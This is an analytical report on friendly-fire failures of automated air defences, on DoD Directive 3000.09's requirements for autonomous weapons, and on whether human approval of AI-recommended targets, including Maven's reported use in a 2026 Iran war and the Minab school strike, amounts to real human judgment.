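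The sailors on watch did not know that the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's data link to other ships and aircraft had also failed repeatedly. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports. The crew also thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but an officer responsible for overseeing the engagement gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

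The problems of the earlier cases occurred together on the Gettysburg, where the equipment gave the crew incomplete information and they filled the gaps with their expectations. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", which means that subordinates did not press their doubts hard enough. TADMUS had tried to teach crews to do this. One failure after 36 years does not prove that the training was useless, and nobody knows how many mistakes it prevented. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group it was defending, which left little time to practise as a team.

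The Navy judged this captain more severely than it had judged Rogers, and relieved him of command. Investigators measured his decision against all the information available to him, including what his crew had failed to pass on, and found it "neither responsible nor prudent". By that standard, the correct altitude on the adviser's console would have counted against Rogers too.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

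Better training has the strongest support, provided it includes machine failures. Parasuraman's participants caught more errors when the machine's reliability varied, and Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases, including ones the system gets wrong. After 2003 the Army began teaching operators to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Navy started 15 training initiatives after the Gettysburg shootdown but has not published their results.

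Displays can show uncertainty that a single symbol hides. The Patriot screen in Kuwait showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A more useful display might have added that the battery had no codes for one type of IFF and that the flight path also fitted a landing aircraft. On the Gettysburg, a warning that the IFF system was unreliable would have undermined the belief that an aircraft without a friendly signal must be hostile. According to TWZ, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since that incident and found that the IFF problem affected other ships. But a display helps only if someone looks at it, and the adviser on the Vincennes missed the right number even though it was directly in front of him.

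A forced check deals with that problem by making a person look. For example, before a ship's captain could fire, a second officer might have to read the target's altitude aloud from a separate console. This would take a few seconds and would probably have exposed the false descent. But a second check would not have helped much near Karbala if interference created the false track, because several Patriot stations could have shown the same track.

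More time to refuse would probably have saved the Tornado, but time alone is not enough. Rogers waited two more minutes after the aircraft reached 20 miles, while the reports he received got worse. Waiting is also dangerous when the threat is real. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively put the batteries out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

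Hawley still favours a high degree of automation against a large missile attack. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control when missiles and friendly aircraft share the sky. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. British investigators found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. A corridor would have protected the Tornado without requiring a frightened Patriot crew to notice within one minute that their computer was wrong.

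## What does Directive 3000.09 require, and what does it leave open?

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let people exercise judgment and to be tested to show that they work as expected. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, although most defensive ones are exempt. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon or define how much human judgment is "appropriate".

Several of the directive's requirements address problems that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for talks at the United Nations, cites studies of those accidents as evidence that failures often result from operator error, which better training and procedures could prevent. Hawley blamed operators less, and the directive also regulates the work of designers and testers.

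### Requirements for every weapon

The directive covers armed systems from guided missiles to drones. It does not apply to unarmed aircraft, cyber weapons or mines, so a mine like CAPTOR falls outside it despite selecting its own target.

Suppose a company is developing a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives onto it. This one uses a machine-learning model to recognise armoured vehicles. The Department of Defense requires "rigorous" testing in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Testers would have to try the munition on decoys and on tanks under camouflage nets, and look for unexpected behaviour. They would also have to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data, as Maven's developers had to do for Ukraine. Once the munition is in service, the military must watch for changes in its software or surroundings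 that call for more tests.

The munition must also keep to the commander's intended time and area. In the US paper's example, a ceasefire takes effect after a commander has authorised an attack. Hitting the authorised target could then count as an "unintended engagement", the directive's term for the accidents it is meant to minimise. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. A commander might let the munition search one valley for ten minutes or, if tests supported it, a much larger area for hours.

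The directive requires a display that trained operators can easily understand, that shows which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and that reports the system's status. This standard was already in force in December 2024, when the Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF system was faulty. However, Aegis is decades older than the directive, and the directive's design rules do not by themselves fix equipment already in service.

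Each service must certify that its operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. Lawyers must also review every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, for consistency with the law of war.

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 definition, minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fired would carry no such risk but would be useless. However, the directive gives no figure for an acceptable risk. It assigns the work on minimum thresholds to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

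Weapons that use AI must also follow the five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020.

| Principle | What it requires | What it could mean for the loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | The commander answers for the decision to launch |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Developers check whether the model makes more mistakes with some civilian vehicles than with others |
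| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design | Developers record where the training images came from |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and testers check it within them | A model tested on tanks in a desert does not hunt trucks in a city |
| Governable | The department can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | The munition can abandon an attack |

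These principles are too general for a tester to apply directly. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and the department's chief AI officer must turn them into requirements that engineers can test.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

The 2023 directive contains a flowchart of four questions. A weapon goes through the ordinary approval process if the answer to any question is "yes", and to senior review if all four answers are "no". The table applies the questions to a ship's gun with an automatic mode, the loitering munition and a drone that finds and attacks individual people.

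| Question | Ship's defensive gun | Loitering munition that picks its own vehicle | Drone that selects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or will it be only semi-autonomous? | No | No | No |
| Does it defend people's ships, vehicles or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, under supervision and only by striking equipment? | Yes | No, it is not a defensive weapon | No, it targets people |
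| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles, under supervision and only by striking equipment? | No need to ask | No | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No need to ask | No | No |
| Result | Ordinary approval | Senior review | Senior review |

The gun's exemption covers only "materiel" targets, so it would not apply if the Navy wanted the gun to fire automatically at swimmers near the hull. Materiel means equipment, and an aircraft counts as materiel even with a pilot aboard, so the rule protects someone on foot more than it protects the crew of a misidentified jet.

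The loitering munition would not need senior review if an operator had to choose each vehicle on a screen, because it would then be semi-autonomous. It would need the review if it could also select vehicles itself. An operator's veto would not exempt it, because it searches for targets and does not defend anything.

The drone that selects people to attack would be the hardest to approve, but the directive does not forbid it. Senior officials would have to verify that its design accounts for risks to everyone who is not a target, and lawyers would have to conclude that forces could use it lawfully. That legal conclusion would be difficult to reach if the drone could not distinguish fighters from civilians or detect that a fighter was surrendering. The drone would not need senior review if a soldier chose each person it attacked.

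Weapons that need the review go through it twice. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research under secretary's place as the third approver. At the first stage, the officials examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they look for results, including evidence that operators can use the weapon with appropriate judgment. Research, prototypes and experiments before formal development don't need this approval.

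An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings make it substantially different. If engineers retrained the loitering munition to attack fuel trucks, they would probably have to return to the senior officials. Retraining it every month on new pictures of the same tanks is a less clear case, because each update would change the model only a little and the directive does not define when small changes add up to a substantial one.

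The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", another term that the directive leaves undefined. Any one of the four reviewing officials can request the waiver. In *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch warned that under a similar clause, only the legal review would remain mandatory. That overstated the danger, because the waiver did not cover the directive's general duty to test weapons, and it still does not. Under a waiver, the military would still have to test the weapon and have lawyers review it, but the senior officials would not have to check the results.

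### How human reaction time became a rule

The exemption for the ship's gun applies to "time-critical or saturation attacks". A single missile that leaves a gun crew five seconds to respond is time-critical, and four that arrive together could be a saturation attack. Since people can't approve every shot in time, the directive allows the crew to switch on the automatic mode beforehand, as long as they can intervene while it is running.

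The directive does not define a "time-critical" attack in seconds. The threshold depends on the weapon, the threat and the crew. In its 2018 paper, the United States argued that "less human involvement might be more appropriate" for defences such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, because machines can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than human gunners. It expected more such situations as the technology improved.

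Slow human reactions are a good reason to automate these weapons, but not to scrutinise them less. In 2003 Patriot crews killed three allied airmen within two weeks, partly because of limited training and misleading displays. Senior officials check training and displays in the review, but a new weapon of the same kind would be exempt from it, though the general requirements for testing and training would still apply. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that existing reviews are sufficient for defences that militaries have used for decades. But Patriot had been in service for about 20 years before the 2003 shootdowns, so long use is weak evidence that a defence is safe around friendly aircraft.

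The 2023 revision also extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, where reaction time is a weaker justification. This part of the rule does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, points out the missing condition in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line comparison of the two versions. Without that condition, a gun on a robot boat could be exempt even if its operator had plenty of time to approve each shot.

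Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told the news site Breaking Defense that the exemption from senior review depends heavily on the word "defending". He imagined a four-legged supply robot with a cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could start fighting without having gone through that review. A commander who sent the robot there to start a fight would be abusing the exemption, but the directive does not define where defence ends.

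The revision also allows the weapon and the base it defends to be in different places, connected by a network. According to Breaking Defense, such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and nobody was on site to stop it. The directive partly guards against this by requiring operator-supervised weapons to be designed so that operators can intervene even after a failure, and it lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. But it does not explicitly require the weapon to hold fire when it loses contact with its supervisor.

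### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Exempt supervised defences | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms | Also networked defences and those protecting uncrewed vehicles |
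| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
| Modified weapons | No detailed rule on repeating the senior review | A new review after substantial changes |
| Requesting a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| AI | No specific requirements | Five ethical principles, and technology that relevant staff can audit and explain |

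The limit on area is the most important new restriction. Scharre concludes that it prevents the department from fielding autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

The old rule on lost communications was meant to stop a semi-autonomous drone from choosing targets itself if an enemy jammed its link to its operator. The 2023 text drops the rule, but a drone that can choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The old rule was clear and easy to check, whereas designers now have to work out this requirement from the definitions.

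Scharre considers "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, because no finite set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war. But officials decide how much confidence is sufficient, so the strictness of the new wording depends on them.

### Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Most governments that discussed the human role at an April 2018 meeting used the phrase "human control", according to Human Rights Watch (2018). Only a few, including the United States, mentioned "judgment" or "intervention".

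Michael Meier, a US delegate, had explained the American position two years earlier in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016). He called "meaningful human control" subjective and hard to understand. He also argued that people influence a weapon throughout its development and use, so the discussion should not focus only on the moment it engages a target.

The 2018 US paper makes a better argument. An operator can control every part of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike the machine recommends. A machine can also take control away from a person and still carry out their intentions. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, an Air Force system takes over, pulls it clear and then returns control to the pilot, who presumably intended to avoid a crash.

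These examples show that control is not enough, but it may still be necessary. A commander who launches a radar-hunting drone may have exercised excellent judgment and still be unable to stop it when the enemy surrenders. A rule could require both judgment and control. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that in March 2026 several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. Governments were still sharply divided, and a conference to review the treaty was due that November.

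The United States also has a practical reason to avoid the word "control". Horowitz writes that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. A treaty based on that standard might therefore restrict weapons that American forces already use. Meier told the 2016 meeting that Patriot, Aegis and homing torpedoes were not "lethal autonomous weapons" and that the talks were about future technology. Yet the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

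### What "appropriate" leaves to the commander

Meier's complaint about "meaningful" applies equally to "appropriate". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, objected that it was unclear how much judgment the United States thought an individual attack required. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet the standard.

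The directive gives no answer. If each of the 12 weapons proposed a target every two minutes, the operator would have an average of ten seconds for each decision. That might be enough to confirm that a lone missile launcher in a desert is the right target, but it is hardly enough to check a crowded street for civilians. If the weapons could fire without approval, the operator would have the same ten seconds to notice an error and stop the right weapon.

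The directive requires designers to let people exercise appropriate judgment, and senior officials check that the design does this for the planned use. In the field, commanders decide how many weapons each operator supervises, how large an area the weapons search and when to switch on an automatic mode. They must stay within the rules of engagement and the uses the department has approved. The directive does not limit how long operators can stay on watch or set a minimum amount of sleep, although both affect whether they will notice a mistake.

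A single minimum time would not suit every weapon. Ten seconds is far too long for a Phalanx gun and may be far too short for a strike on a building. The department could still set a minimum for each kind of weapon, or require commanders to record why they considered a level of supervision appropriate. Either would preserve most of the directive's flexibility and give investigators something to check after an accident.

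### Objections to the directive and Horowitz's defence

Part of the dispute comes from misreadings of the 2012 text. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, and believed it recognised a "basic requirement" for a human in the loop in decisions to use lethal force. An American official repeated the second mistake to NOTUS in 2026. Kahn (2023) notes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that some leaders in the department also treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems.

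In its response to the 2023 version, Human Rights Watch objected that the directive still allows autonomous weapons to target people, lets officials waive the review and does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate. It no longer relied on the idea of a moratorium. The group wants a ban on weapons that select people as targets and on any that operate without meaningful human control.

It also criticised the removal of several references to "control". One deleted phrase concerned the "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", such as hackers. An unnamed official told advocacy groups that the department had removed the word for "technical accuracy" and because it raised questions about how control differed from judgment. Deleting the phrase about unauthorised parties changed little, since the new text still requires protection against their interference with a weapon,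 but it fits a broader American effort to keep "control" out of the rules.

Human Rights Watch also objects to the revised definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 text covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the 2023 text covers force "against" them. The group fears that the new wording leaves out a strike that hits its target but also damages, for example, a nearby water plant. The official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so serious harm to the water plant should still count. But the old wording was clearer, and the official's explanation does not make the new wording broader.

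Horowitz argues that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and that the belief that it does has slowed useful work. He would drop the language of loops because it suggests constant supervision, which even many ordinary weapons lack. In his view, a person exercises judgment by making an informed decision to use force before the weapon is launched, and remains accountable for the result.

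Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communication is impossible. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches the missile, which nobody can then recall. He compares it to today's radar-guided missiles and says the main difference is a smarter seeker. The comparison is fair if the operator has chosen a particular aircraft. If the missile can attack any aircraft of a given type, the operator has not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the weapon needs senior review.

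His harder cases are a robot aircraft ordered to hunt enemy bombers and an autonomous tank. He thinks the aircraft could be acceptable after rigorous testing, but he would expect much more human oversight of the tank because it could meet a far greater variety of situations and targets. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomous weapons easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield. He also finds it easier to imagine proving that a weapon can identify ships or planes than proving that it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

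Horowitz describes the directive's text correctly, and his examples show that one rule on supervision would not suit every weapon. But he does not fully answer Human Rights Watch. A commander can be accountable for a robot aircraft's mission without being able to prevent its mistake, and that accountability does not help a pilot killed because the aircraft misidentified an airliner. The two sides also agree on more than their arguments suggest. If Horowitz is right that weapons that select individual people are very hard to validate, the military would lose little for now if they were banned. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to give up an option that better technology might one day make acceptable.

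### Has any weapon gone through the review?

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the ...". In January 2023 advocacy groups asked an official whether that had changed, and the official declined to discuss individual weapons. Kahn wrote two months later that there was no evidence of a change. The department's silence since then does not show that a weapon has passed, because the department could have the same reasons for secrecy whether it had approved one or none.

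The lack of reviews up to 2019 has several possible explanations. The department may have developed no weapon that needed one, or officials may have waived the requirement. Developers who thought the directive banned autonomous weapons may never have proposed any. A weapon that needed review could also have been missed because, as Scharre notes, the ordinary acquisition process did not require anyone to ask whether a review was necessary.

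The 2023 directive addresses the last two problems. It set up a working group to advise developers and told the acquisition under secretary to ensure that programmes record why a weapon is exempt. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer process was probably "meant to give a green light" to project managers. That seems right, but clarity also makes the process harder to avoid by accident. Outsiders still can't judge how strict the process is, because the department does not publish its decisions. Congress now requires reports on approvals and waivers.

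### Nuclear weapons are different

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review expressly commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. The commitment covers both "informing and executing" a president's decision, so it applies to people who assess a warning of attack as well as to those who carry out a launch order.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed the need to maintain "human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States thus accepted the word "control" for nuclear weapons after resisting it in the Geneva talks. A month later, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions.

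Horowitz finds the phrase "in the loop" awkward even here, but thinks it arguably makes sense because nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive. The rule is also more practical for nuclear weapons because there is more time to decide. A missile fired from another continent takes roughly half an hour to arrive, which is very little time to decide on nuclear war but hundreds of times longer than a Phalanx operator has. The commitments differ in how firmly they bind future leaders. A new administration can replace the posture review, and the statement with China is not a treaty, but only Congress can repeal section 1638.

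## When software recommends the targets, is a person still deciding?

A person who approves a target recommended by software is still deciding, provided they can find out if the recommendation is wrong and are free to reject it. Otherwise their approval is a formality, much like the Patriot operators' veto in 2003. American forces relied heavily on such software in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon has published almost nothing about how people checked the software's recommendations, or whether it recommended a school that an American missile apparently hit on the first day.

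### From sensor data to a list of targets

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options for a person and leaves the person to act on them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn from data. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a formal programme of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

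The military does not publish how Maven works, but the general steps in such a system are familiar. Suppose a satellite photographs a desert road. An image-recognition model draws a box around a missile launcher and gives it a score, such as 0.94, for how well it matches the launchers in its training images. Other programs search for radar tracks, intercepted calls and earlier reports about the same spot. The system merges the results into one record so that it doesn't count one launcher three times when three sensors detect it. It then ranks the launcher against other possible targets, and a language model may write a short summary for the reviewing officer.

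Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI-enabled systems combined hundreds of intelligence sources in the Iran war. She writes that Maven identified and prioritised targets and that Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, provided "an additional reasoning layer".

People can intervene at several points. An analyst can reject the software's identification of a launcher because the vehicle is a fuel truck, correct the coordinates, or add that a clinic has opened nearby. A targeting officer can move the launcher down the target list or remove it. A lawyer can advise against the strike, and a commander can refuse to order it.

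The software has already filtered the list before the commander sees it, though. If it shows analysts only the objects that score above 0.8, they never see the rest. If the summary omits a report that casts doubt on a target, the commander may not know to ask about it. A ranked list also encourages officers to ask which target to strike first when they should ask whether to strike at all. Wood and colleagues warn that such framing can undermine judgment, and that these systems may worsen automation bias and action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting.

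Scores are easy to misread too. If a model's scores are accurate, about six of every 100 objects that score 0.94 are misidentified. But the score may measure only something narrow, such as whether a building matches an entry in a database. If the entry is ten years old, the building can match it perfectly and still be the wrong target.

Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. Pilots benefit from faster warnings about dangers such as missile batteries, but success with warnings is poor evidence that the target lists are reliable. A false target can get a family killed, which is far worse than the detour a false warning usually causes.

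### Is targeting software a weapon?

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can both select and engage targets. Maven does not fire anything; a person approves the target, and a separate weapon, such as a Tomahawk cruise missile, flies to it. Because a person approved the target, the strike does not involve an autonomous weapon, even if software found and ranked the target and wrote the case for attacking it. The directive's rules on realistic testing, clear displays and operator training plainly apply to the missile, but it is much less clear whether they apply to the software that proposed the target.

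In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the department should close this gap when it updates the directive. They start from the directive's own test, which depends on what the human operator still does rather than on the machine's hardware. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and determines when they strike can perform both functions in that test, selecting targets and engaging them. They would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any "agent" that can do both without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

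Bondar and Mande also cite NSPM-11's requirement that AI systems themselves be controllable. They argue that a definition covering only munitions would miss the software in which the lethal decision is made. They still want the military to field software that can direct thousands of drones, and they think Ukraine and Russia are ahead.

Their argument is convincing for software that can order a strike by itself. A program might pick out a vehicle and send its coordinates to a cheap drone, which flies there and explodes. Together they do the same thing as a loitering munition that finds its own targets, even though the program does the selecting and the drone carries the explosives. A developer should not be able to avoid senior review by dividing the work between the two. Officials might already treat the pair as one weapon system, but an explicit rule would remove the doubt.

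Bondar and Mande's proposed definition would not cover Maven if a person approves each strike. They describe Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that was not built to plan missions or direct masses of drones, and they expect software to act without an operator "soon". A developer could also avoid the definition by adding an "approve" button, even if the person pressing it had no time to think.

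Elsewhere in the paper they go much further and say the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would include Maven, and might also include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. Wood and colleagues argue that critics of military AI should specify which kind of system they mean, because an objection to one often does not apply to another. For example, the objection that a system could mistake a school for a barracks does not apply to a fuel scheduler.

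If developers update the software every week, a full review of each update could leave crews using an older, less accurate version. Legal scholars are debating whether decision-support software needs a fresh legal review when its underlying model changes, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. Defenders of the current scope can also point out that the department's AI principles and the law of war already apply to the people who use Maven, but neither specifies how to test a list of targets.

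A narrower rule would work better than either of CSIS's versions. The department could create a separate category for software that recommends particular targets, which would cover Maven but not the fuel scheduler. It could require realistic tests, operator training and a legal review for this software, even when people approve every strike. The tests should include old and misleading data. Senior officials would need to review only software that can order a strike by itself.

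### A thousand targets in a day

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to the Washington Institute. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped them do this and that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the first day's targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds.

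At 1,000 targets a day, a single team reviewing them one after another around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty such teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes per target. The average over the 38 days was lower, at about 342 targets a day, which would have given each of the 20 teams about 84 minutes per target.

The number of teams is an assumption, because the military has not said how many people reviewed targets. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war, since air bases and headquarters don't move. If each of 1,000 targets needed four hours of work, 50 analysts working eight hours a day could have prepared them all in ten days. Analysts might have studied an air base for months but spent only two minutes on a mobile launcher that appeared that morning. The calculation therefore does not show that anyone approved a strike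 in 86 seconds, that every target received the average time, or that Maven proposed all the targets.

A fast campaign can also produce more mistakes simply because it includes more strikes. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of proposed targets, p is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. Two wrongful strikes then go ahead. If haste lowers the reviewers' success to 50 percent, the number rises to five. Over 13,000 targets, the same assumptions give 26 wrongful strikes with careful review and 65 with hasty review.

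Good software could lower p enough to outweigh both effects, but the military has published no error rates for Iran. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced the technology, and he found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time.

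Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These are informed opinions, but neither account gives measured review times.

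The pressure on reviewers may have grown as the war went on. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July, Cooper had told officials in Washington the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Once forces have struck the targets they prepared in peacetime, new ones have to come from wartime intelligence, which analysts may have less time to check.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators for the United Nations counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Another group of UN experts put the toll at 168 or more in a July letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026).

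The missile was almost certainly American. Shalev identifies it as a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in this war. Shalev also reports that Cooper said in May that the military's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the military has still not officially accepted responsibility.

The building was recognisable as a school well before the war. A satellite image from 1 December 2025 in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows people in front of the school and a wall between it and the compound.

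Nobody has publicly established why American forces struck the school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. All three could be true, but the software's role differs in each. If an old database listed the school as part of the compound, officers working from a paper list could have made the same mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers had used outdated maps to locate a different building. In this case, software might have made an old entry look current by copying it into a new list, or it might have played no part in choosing the target.

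A human can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on AI, by accepting whatever the software proposes. A developer could argue in its defence that a human makes the final decision, but that would not rule out this kind of reliance. Iran has accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in the war, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026), but Iran is not a neutral source.

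The military opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July three sources told CNN that the inquiry had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence (Egypt Independent, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether Maven recommended the school, how old the intelligence was, who approved the strike or how long they spent deciding.

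In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, adds that the mission rejected the possibility that forces had aimed at the compound and hit the school by accident. This finding is still consistent with the explanation that the intelligence was out of date, because forces could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. The mission classed the strike as an "indiscriminate attack". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The United States did not answer the investigators' three letters.

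Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to the Yeshiva World. This could help if the software flags a building to reviewers when nobody has looked at a recent image of it, but would achieve little if the software checks an old database entry against records copied from the same database. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He said militaries seldom get software features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

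### What a real decision needs

The article in The Cove describes a commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's software at 2:47 a.m. for a target with a confidence score of 0.94. Analysts the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the file. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and a lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander improvises a procedure, asks two questions by radio and approves the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months afterwards because nobody had specified what to check.

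Ninety seconds might be enough for a commander to confirm one fact, if they knew whom to ask, but it is not enough to examine 16 hours of analysis. Commanders can gain some time by letting the opportunity to strike pass, which is often possible when the target is a building but much harder when it is a launcher about to fire.

The best-known claim about very short reviews comes from a 2024 +972 Magazine report on Gaza. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the magazine reported that military personnel approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems assist human analysts and do not replace them. If reviews were that short, a reviewer could catch only an obvious mistake.

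To check a target properly, a reviewer needs information the software has not already used. More time with the same information does not help. In Minab, an officer could have spent an hour confirming that the coordinates matched an old database entry, but a few minutes with the December satellite image might have raised doubts about the building. The Cove proposes that the lawyer use evidence that does not come from the AI to assess whether the target is lawful. It also suggests requiring a second officer's approval for riskier strikes. This will work best if that officer consults a different source.

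Reviewers also need to know what the software's score measures, which mistakes the model tends to make and whether its developers have recently changed it. The Cove recommends that an operator read out the score, the model's name and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each item. This makes a warning hard to overlook, but it does not teach the commander what a score such as 0.94 means.

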